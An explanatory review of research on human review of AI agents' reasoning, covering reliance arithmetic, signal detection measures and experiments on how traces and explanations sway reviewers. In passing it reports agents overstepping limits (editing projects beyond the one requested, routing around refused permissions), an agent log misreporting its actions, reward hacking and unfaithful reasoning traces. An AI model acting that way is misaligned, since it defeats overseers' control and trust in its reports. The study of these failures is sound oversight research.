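# Human review of AI agents' reasoning and the quality of decisions

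## What review of an AI's reasoning involves and how its effect is measured

In human review of AI reasoning, a person examines an AI system's answer, or an account of how the system reached it, before anyone acts on the result, mainly to catch mistakes. Doctors review the output of diagnostic software, teachers review automatic grades, and programmers review code that an AI wrote. Researchers can measure whether review improves the final decisions, but the result depends heavily on what they compare the reviewed decisions with.

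A developer might use an AI coding tool to fix a fault that keeps logging customers out of a website. The tool opens some files, edits two of them and runs the tests. Midway, it stops for permission to run a command on the developer's computer. At the end, it shows the changed lines with a paragraph describing the fix. The tool is an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The developer is the reviewer, the person who can accept, change or reject the agent's answer, reasoning or actions.

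The developer has to check the agent's actions as well as its code, because a command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

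While the agent works, the developer may see a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its answer and, for an agent, also the record of its steps. Often the developer can see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, explains that a different model writes the displayed summary and that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Newer models omit the summary unless the developer turns it on. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes an interface that shows the developer only an identifier, a string of letters and digits, in place of the model's internal reasoning.

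The model writes the paragraph that accompanies finished code after it has produced the answer, and this explanation may not reflect how the model got there. Researchers call a trace or explanation faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the step-by-step accounts that accompany AI answers as a form of presentation, which may or may not match what the system did. Even a plain list of actions can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a food order, when the agent had added two.

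### Forms of review

The simplest form of review is reading and approving, but even then the amount of scrutiny can vary widely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take an action but reject 39% of its plans. Some of that gap may exist because plans are wrong more often than individual commands.

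Correcting goes further because the reviewer contributes their own changes. Magentic-UI, the browser-operating agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets its user rewrite the plan before work starts and take over the browser partway through. Questioning involves pressing the AI for reasons or evidence. The reviewer may also get help from a critic, an AI used to point out flaws in another AI's output.

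A reviewer can also judge an argument between AIs. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. In self-debate, which needs no human judge, one model or several copies of it argue different positions before an answer is given. Developers can also train a model on a judge's verdicts. The judge's mistakes then do lasting damage, because the model can learn to score well by exploiting them, which is known as reward hacking.

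Reviewers also choose when to check an agent's work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 50.5% set limits before the agent starts, 69.2% interrupt or redirect it while it works, and 52.3% check the result afterwards; many do more than one of these. Two thirds check the reasoning trace or logs, though 42.1% say they sometimes cut this short or skip it because of lack of time, fatigue or too much text. An experiment in which participants read every trace therefore measures review under more favourable conditions than in ordinary practice.

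### Three comparisons

Researchers can measure how often a person working with an AI reaches the right decision and compare that rate with the rate for the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two is better.

Each comparison answers a different practical question. A hospital whose doctors now work unaided needs to know whether they decide better with the AI, while a company that could let its agent run unattended needs to know whether adding a human reviewer improves on the agent alone. The pairing itself adds accuracy only if the person and the AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. This is possible only if the reviewer contributes something the AI lacks, for example by making different mistakes or by having private information (facts relevant to the decision that the AI does not have).

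The same results can suggest that review helps or that it doesn't, depending on the comparison. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts make when one side fails to respond, and lists accuracy on seven legal requirements in columns marked T, H and DA. If these stand for the tool, the human and the assisted human, as the accompanying comparisons suggest, then on last payment date and limitation period the person alone scored 0.78, the assisted person 0.87 and the tool alone 0.88. Assistance raised the person's accuracy by nine points, but the assisted person was still one point less accurate than the tool alone. The order was the same on five other requirements. On the seventh, whether the request matches the complaint, the assisted person scored highest, at 0.93 against 0.91 for the tool and 0.90 for the person alone. A gap of a point or two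 is weak evidence on its own, but assisted reviewers commonly score between the unassisted person and the tool when the AI is somewhat better than its reviewer.

### The arithmetic of a yes/no decision

The comparison with the AI alone comes down to a short formula. Say the decision has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability *p*. The reviewer accepts a share *a* of its right answers and rejects a share *r* of its wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, and rejecting a right answer produces a mistake. Final accuracy is therefore

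*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*.

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and its rate is 1 − *r*. Underreliance means rejecting an AI's answer when it is right, and its rate is 1 − *a*.

Review beats the AI alone when the formula gives more than *p*. Moving the terms around, the errors caught, (1 − *p*)·*r*, must outnumber the right answers spoiled, *p*·(1 − *a*). That is the same as requiring

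*r*/(1 − *a*) > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to reject a wrong answer than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one.

A reviewer with *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.40 wrongly rejects one right answer in twenty and catches two errors in five, so they are eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If they review 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time, they catch 120 of the 300 errors and spoil 35 of the 700 right answers, and accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.785. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer catches 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 45 of the 900 right answers, and accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.895. The break-even point is *p* = 8/9, or about 0.89.

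| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review | Change in percentage points | Largest share of right answers the reviewer can reject and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.785 | +8.5 | 17.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.840 | +4.0 | 10.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.895 | −0.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.9225 | −2.75 | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.9445 | −4.55 | 0.4% |

The last column keeps *r* at 0.40. A better AI needs a more discriminating reviewer, and the requirement rises steeply. At 99% accuracy, a reviewer who catches two errors in five lowers overall accuracy if they spoil more than about one right answer in 250. The table probably understates the requirement, since it assumes that a better AI's errors are as easy to spot as a worse one's.

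The condition is harder to meet with more than two options, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one. A developer who rejects a faulty fix, for example, still needs to find one that works. If the reviewer corrects only a share *f* of the errors they catch, *r·f* replaces *r* in both formulas.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed version of the sum, which starts from the person's own first answer. Here *h* is the person's unaided accuracy. Among cases when they first disagreed with the AI, *H* is the share of right advice they adopt and *F* is the share of wrong advice they adopt. If people never change an answer the AI agrees with, and the person and the AI err independently, accuracy is *h·p* + *h*(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*p·H*. In the simpler notation, *a* equals *h* + (1 − *h*)*H*, and *r* equals *h*(1 − *F*).

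Their data cover over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases it was right and the person at first disagreed, and people then adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% of cases it was wrong and the person disagreed, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These figures imply an accuracy of roughly 69% for people alone and 73 or 74% for people with advice, compared with 77% for the AI. The estimates are rough because the figures are rounded averages over very different tasks. They give an *a* of about 0.82 and an *r* of about 0.45, so people were about 2.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio would have had to be about 3.3 for people with advice to match the AI alone.

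### Measuring what the reviewer contributes

Counting how often people agree with the AI does not measure *a* or *r*. A person who accepts everything from an AI that is usually right will have a high agreement rate and good results without exercising any judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, and reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

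Most of those studies ask the person for an answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four outcomes of this design that provide information about reliance. When the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, the person can either keep their answer or switch, and switching is overreliance. When the person is wrong at first and the AI is right, switching is the correct response and keeping the original answer is underreliance. If the first answer already matches the AI's, researchers can't learn anything about reliance, because the person would have given the same answer without the AI.

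The design fits agents badly because the developer with the broken login never writes a fix before reading the agent's, so there is no first answer to compare. Also, the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, and a novice's ability to catch errors is a poor predictor of an expert's.

Planting errors makes it possible to measure the effect of review when there is no first answer to compare against. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, and in each session swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, so *r* was 0.136 for this task. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic had a product decision to justify, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose. The formula also needs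 *a*, which this figure does not provide because it depends on how many safe commands people refuse.

### Discrimination and threshold

Two reviewers can differ in *a* and *r* because one is better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination) or because one needs less doubt before rejecting an answer (threshold). A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious catches more errors but also rejects more right answers, without getting better at telling them apart. In the extreme case, where a reviewer rejects 5% of answers at random, *r*/(1 − *a*) equals 1, and the reviewer improves on the AI only if it is wrong more often than right.

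Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separately measures how well a reviewer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and how readily the reviewer rejects answers. In this model, each answer seems more or less sound to the reviewer. Right answers seem sounder on average than wrong ones, and the impressions for each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The discrimination score, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread. The threshold is the level of apparent soundness below which the reviewer rejects an answer.

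The reviewer with *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.40 has a *d′* of about 1.39. If *d′* stays fixed and the reviewer uses the best threshold for each AI, they should reject slightly more answers from the AI that is right 70% of the time, which raises accuracy from 0.785 to 0.793. They should reject far fewer from the AI that is right 90% of the time, only about 1% of its right answers and 19% of its errors. Accuracy is then about 0.909, just above the AI's own 0.90. A well-chosen threshold therefore removes the loss in the table, but the gain over the AI alone is under one percentage point, compared with nine for the weaker AI, and any larger gain requires the reviewer to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

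People often set their threshold for deferring to an AI too high or too low. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets kept their own answer too readily, and would have gained three or four points on average by always deferring to the AI. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. Incentives can cause either error. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who adopts the AI's recommendation whenever confidence in their own answer falls below a threshold. If an evaluator sees the worker relying on AI and marks them down for it, the worker lowers the threshold and ignores advice that would have made them more accurate. Rewarding the worker for relying on AI raises the threshold too far.

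A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a change comes from the share of errors caught or the share of correct work rejected, and counting only caught errors can mislead. Chen and colleagues had five AI models stand in for human reviewers and check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied how detailed the accompanying trace was. The share of errors caught stayed at 99% or above throughout, but as the trace grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. People may well respond differently, but a study that counts only the errors they catch would also miss any change in how much correct work they reject.

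### What accuracy leaves out

The formula treats every mistake as equally bad. If a missed error does harm *L* and a needless rejection does harm *C*, review is worth having when *r*/(1 − *a*) exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *C*/*L*. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands and refuses 3% of the safe ones. Review is then worth having only if a missed danger does more than about 220 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Deleting a customer database easily meets that threshold, but deleting a file that the developer can restore in a minute does not. Including the time the reviewer spends reading would raise the threshold further.

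Accountability is a reason for human review even when the reviewer does not improve accuracy. A court or professional body can hold a doctor responsible for a diagnosis but, as Berger and colleagues note, it cannot hold an algorithm responsible. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) add a legal reason in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, which is that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A signature alone does not amount to oversight. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for instance), and be motivated to do the job properly. If the overseer knows too little to recognise a problem but is still held responsible, the organisation gains little beyond someone to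 blame. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that current displays of agents' steps create an "illusion of accountability".

Consent also matters, because people have a claim to decide what happens on their own computers and with their own data, whether or not they decide well. Approval is only a rough record of consent. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, and it had permission for every edit. Another practitioner refused several requests, and the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limits they had set.

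Some decisions also have no right answer until the person decides what they want, so *p* has no value before then. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result was often subjective and shifted while they watched the agent work. One participant noticed an error in the output and decided it was acceptable. Others changed their request after seeing the agent's supposedly final answer. In tasks like these, much of the review consists of working out what the person wants.

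## How reading an AI's reasoning changes a person's judgement

Reading an AI's reasoning can help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones, or it can make them more likely to accept any answer. In most experiments, people who see the reasons agree with the AI more often, but their accuracy improves little or not at all. Better results come mainly from tasks where people can check the reasons themselves.

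### A hiring decision with a missing fact

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested what happens when the reviewer has information the AI lacks. They asked 752 people on an online research platform to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the correct decision was set by a formula that gave most weight to personality fit. Participants had ten past decisions to learn from and earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

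For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI had only the education and experience scores. In the last 20, participants also had the personality score, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. The researchers had tuned the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first 20 rounds and less accurate in the last 20.

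One group saw only the recommendation, after an animation with the words "AI is thinking". A second group read one paragraph of reasoning before the recommendation, and a third read three. For a candidate with the lowest education score and middling experience, the reasoning cited a past applicant who had the same experience and a much better education but didn't get the job.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person has the extra fact | Accuracy gained from the extra fact |
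|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups rightly relied less on the AI once they had the personality score. But agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 points among people who saw no reasoning and by only about 9 points among those who saw brief or extensive reasoning. Those who saw reasoning also gained less accuracy from the score. Chance alone would produce a shortfall as large as the brief group's about 4 times in 100, and one as large as the extensive group's about twice in 1,000.

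The accuracy result needs careful interpretation, because the gain may have shrunk both because people did worse in the second phase and because they did better in the first. Chen, Gao and Liang say that reasoning brought modest accuracy gains while people and the AI had the same information, which would leave less to gain later. The agreement rates are clearer evidence. When people could see the personality score, those who had read reasoning sided with the AI about four points more often, even though it was now less accurate than they were.

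The participants read a version of the model's reasoning that a model had rewritten, not the raw text. For the extensive version, the researchers asked for three alternative reasons supporting the final decision, in the voice of someone working it out on the spot. For the brief version, they told the model not to end with a phrase such as "difficult to decide". Raw traces often contain doubts and changes of direction, from which a reader could tell that an answer is unreliable, and the rewriting probably removed many of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the tidy summaries that commercial products display than about raw traces.

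### Right and wrong answers accepted

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how often people accept an AI's right answers and, separately, how often they accept its wrong ones. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, assuming the graduates could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

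Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the AI's answer. The second also saw the raw reasoning trace of DeepSeek R1, the model that produced the answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace instead. The fourth read a one-sided explanation, in which a different model argued that the answer was correct. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, in which that model argued both for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided explanation to conference peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else weighs them.

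| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of their verdicts | *d′* | AI accuracy at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | 59% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | 62% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 62% |
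| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | 65% |

The last two columns follow from the acceptance rates, using the discrimination score and the break-even condition for a yes/no decision.

The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim about traces. According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and only the two-sided explanation helps people tell the difference. But compared with people who saw no explanation, those who read the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. Their verdicts were as accurate as those of the two-sided group, and their *d′* was slightly higher. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points, and it raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14.

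The paper also reports "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People who saw no explanation again did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for those who saw the trace and 40.9% for those who saw the two-sided explanation.

People reached the same accuracy with the trace as with the two-sided explanation. The trace made them accept more right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. The two-sided explanation made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, by about seven percentage points each. It would be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

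Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the difference between two groups in how often they accepted either kind has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and probably more because each person made several judgements. The trace's effect on right answers is about twice that size. The drop in wrong answers accepted with the two-sided explanation is about seven points, which could easily be chance.

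Even if the rates are taken at face value, the reviewers performed poorly. Reviewers with the full trace would be more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI were right less than about 65% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved in the same way, final accuracy would fall to 72% when reviewers had the trace and to 59% when they had no explanation.

The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, however, and reviewers would presumably accept more answers from one they had learned was usually right. The calculation also assumes that reviewers who reject a wrong answer then find the right one. If they had to guess among three remaining options, the break-even accuracy for the trace would fall from 65% to 38%.

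The abstract's claim fits older research better than it fits this experiment. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI whether or not it was correct. Explanations at that time typically highlighted parts of the input or scored how much each factor mattered, rather than presenting a fluent argument. The result is a precedent for the current experiments, but it doesn't establish that fluent reasoning has the same effect.

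### Reasons for a judgement call

Many decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. MIT Solve, a programme that supports ventures with a social purpose, screens large numbers of submissions to decide which deserve a closer look. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 real submissions. Evaluators worked without AI, with only an AI's recommendation to pass or reject, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

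The team's conclusions have changed between versions of the paper. In an early version, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, evaluators who had AI help, with or without written reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission. The reasons made no difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the submission. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. This held for both experts and non-experts. The 2025 conference abstract by Lane and colleagues reported that both kinds of AI help did better than unaided screening, but found no extra benefit from the reasons.

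The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports as its main finding that AI recommendations improved decisions only when they were given without reasons. It should take precedence over the earlier abstract, which reported that evaluators who read reasons did better than those who worked alone.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators who saw an AI's recommendations, with or without its reasons, agreed with them about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for evaluators who never saw them. The reasons mainly had an effect when the AI recommended rejection, making evaluators more likely to follow it. Measured against the decisions of four human experts, these evaluators rejected more submissions that should have been kept, but accepted fewer that should have been rejected.

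Total agreement was about the same with and without reasons, so the reasons seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistakes do more damage. For a funder looking for unusual ideas, the worst mistake is rejecting a good one, while a fraud department might welcome extra caution. The benchmark is also the opinion of four people at an early stage, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

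Specialists can be just as easy to steer when the evidence supports more than one choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a trial from Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis included four choices, such as which method to use, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants followed the agent on 86% of these choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

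Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent gave all of them arguments for its recommendation, so the trial can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of having a recommendation at all. Both options were sound, so following the agent wasn't an error. The worry is that many analysts using the same agent would favour the same option, and readers couldn't tell from their written accounts that the agent had influenced them.

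### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

People often miss errors in an AI's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one example each of an AI judging whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. Each example had an image, a short text and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

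Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the examples with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and 39.4% of those with a missing step, compared with 15.5% of the sound examples. This gives a *d′*, a measure of how well readers told flawed examples from sound ones, of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions. The researchers also found that omissions were the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56 to 68% of it. Some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case the figure for omissions understates how well they can spot them.

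People who missed a flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 versus 4.21 on a seven-point scale). People who noticed a flaw agreed less, at 3.30. Everyone was asked to look for a flaw before giving these ratings, and readers without that prompt would probably find fewer.

Park and colleagues also varied the wording, from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to neutral to confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged examples, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed with the wording. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

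That may be right, but confident wording may instead have changed only people's threshold for reporting an error, leaving them just as able to tell sound reasoning from flawed. The three rates for tone average about 46%, whereas the detection rates for the three kinds of flaw average 58%, so the tone figures seem to include the sound examples, where reporting an error is a false alarm.

Explanations can raise people's reliance on an AI without strongly persuasive language. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 67 to 76% of the time. Three of the four groups also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive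 style.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the bare prediction, but the effect was weaker with the extreme version, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. An unplanned follow-up analysis suggests why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the one for correct predictions. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI with either the bare prediction or the neutral explanation, compared with about 23% with the persuasive explanations, though that difference could be due to chance.

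### Why reasons persuade

One possible explanation is that people check less when they read the AI's reasoning. The latest MIT Solve paper, in Wright's account, attributes the loss of useful corrections to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers some support from eye tracking, which showed that explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were judging. But they accepted no more of the AI's advice than they did without explanations, so looking less at the evidence doesn't always lead to more agreement.

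The hiring experiment limits how much this mechanism can explain. Participants had to look at the candidate and commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, yet the displayed reasoning still swayed some of them. They may not have gone back to the scores afterwards. The exam problems are a stronger test because most participants could not verify the answers. They still accepted 64.5% of answers with the trace and 66.0% with the one-sided explanation, compared with 57.3% with no explanation, although these differences are uncertain with groups of 25.

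Another possible explanation is length, since people may treat a longer argument as a better one without weighing its content. Chen, Gao and Liang expected this from earlier research on persuasion, but found that one paragraph of reasoning raised agreement about as much as three. They also made the group without reasoning wait as long as the group with brief reasoning, so a longer wait doesn't explain the second group's extra agreement. Marusich and colleagues kept their explanations to similar lengths, so length doesn't explain the differences between the three styles, though having any text at all may still have had an effect.

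Neither experiment tested traces as long as real ones. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite an average trace length of over 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one small model on mathematical questions. A reviewer will skim a text that long or give up on it, and may react to its length in ways that an experiment using three paragraphs wouldn't show.

Reasons may also give people a feeling of understanding that they mistake for knowing the answer is right. The MIT Solve researchers call this an "illusion of explanatory depth". The most direct evidence comes from the exam experiment, in which Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which came from a model that had not produced the answer, and for 56.5% of the traces, which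 came from the model that had. The traces may not be faithful either, but they are more closely connected to the original work.

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their verdicts were correct. A confusing trace may be a useful warning. However, participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe it. With the two-sided explanation, accuracy was higher among people who found it helpful (64.0%) than among those who didn't (50.9%).

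Some of the added agreement is reasonable. Someone who knows less than the AI should often defer to it, and a sensible argument is some evidence that the AI has understood the problem. In the first phase of the hiring experiment, agreeing more was the right response because the AI was more accurate than the participants. This defence doesn't apply to the second phase, when participants knew that the AI lacked a relevant score and its reasoning gave them no new information about it.

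### When readers can check the reasons

Explanations helped most in a task that gave people all the evidence they needed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several forms of AI support and found that people solving verbal logic problems performed best with explanations written by a language model. Readers can check each step of such an explanation against the problem's premises, so they don't need to take any of it on trust.

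Explanations looked worse in other results from the same research, where people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors with explanations and 37.5% with a display of how probable the AI considered each answer. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts how the researchers changed their interpretation of the results. In the first version, titled "The Persuasion Paradox", they wrote that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. In an August 2026 revision, they dropped the word "persuasion", reported that the differences in error-catching across the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance, and concluded that no single kind works best everywhere.

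The MIT Solve experiment is consistent with the idea that the effect of reading an AI's reasons depends on whether the reader checks them. Written reasons increased agreement with the AI on subjective criteria, where an evaluator has little to check them against, but made no difference on objective ones. The early version of the paper also reports mouse clicks. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if it gave written reasons. This doesn't prove that reading caused the overruling, because an evaluator who already doubted the AI would also have looked harder.

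Expertise can help people check an AI's answers. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports an experiment on diagnosing skin cancer in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. DHInsights (2026), describing what appears to be the same study, says that the clinicians were primary care doctors and that some participants saw only a prediction while others read an explanation from a language model. It also says that the explanations sometimes did more harm than good. The doctors' advantage may therefore have come more from their knowledge of skin than from the explanations. The MIT Solve evaluators are a partial counterexample, since reasons swayed experts and non-experts alike, but "expert" there meant someone connected with the programme, such as an employee, sponsor or reviewer.

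People who can solve a problem may still not benefit from an explanation of it. In the exam experiment, participants who said they knew the answer immediately were right in 80.0% of their verdicts with no explanation, 79.2% with a summary of the trace, and only 63.6% with the full trace. These figures are especially rough because few participants knew any answer immediately. Those who said they could not solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time with no explanation and 58.9% with the trace. Explanations plausibly help most when a reader doesn't have the answer but can recognise a bad step. Among participants who thought they could solve the problem given more time, accuracy rose from 47.4% with no explanation to 61.7% with the trace and 64.0% with the two-sided explanation.

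A better layout can make checking easier. Felder and colleagues divided traces into labelled phases with short summaries, which readers could open to see the original text. The 18 participants described the model's approach more accurately and with less effort than when they had the raw trace. The experiment measured understanding of the reasoning, so it remains unclear whether the layout would also improve readers' decisions about the answer.

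Checking the reasons an AI gives won't reveal factors it didn't take into account. The hiring managers in the experiment could compare the AI's paragraph with the ten past cases and find every statement accurate, but the recommendation could still be wrong because the AI did not have the personality score. Park and colleagues' readers found omissions like this the hardest kind of flaw to spot. The researchers had told the hiring managers about the missing score, and they still gave the AI's recommendation more weight after reading its reasons.

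## Finding errors in an agent's steps and reports

People who review an agent's work often miss its errors, even when they understand the task and have a full record of what the agent did. Better displays can make reviewing quicker and more comfortable, but the small experiments so far offer little evidence that they help people catch more errors.

### What the reviewer has to check

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked users of Magentic-UI to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The agent first shows the user a plan. As it works, descriptions of its actions accumulate on one side of the screen, grouped under short summaries, and the other side shows the live browser and saved screenshots. At the end, the agent gives an answer and summarizes the process.

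The answer is a single sum of money, but the reviewer has to check everything that went into it. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and Washington residents have their own prices, so the agent had to choose a day and decide whether the family lived in Washington. It usually did this without asking. There wasn't always one right choice. Of the three participants who saw a problem with the ticket price, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price.

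Long tasks also give the agent more chances to go wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports a median of 59 agent actions in the coding sessions it covers. If each action had an independent 99% chance of being right, about 45% of such sessions would contain at least one wrong action. Agents fix some of their own mistakes, so fewer sessions would end in a wrong result, but the reviewer still has to find one or two bad steps among dozens of good ones.

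Reading an agent's full log is rarely practical. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read.

### Whether the record is accurate

Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace would show that. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

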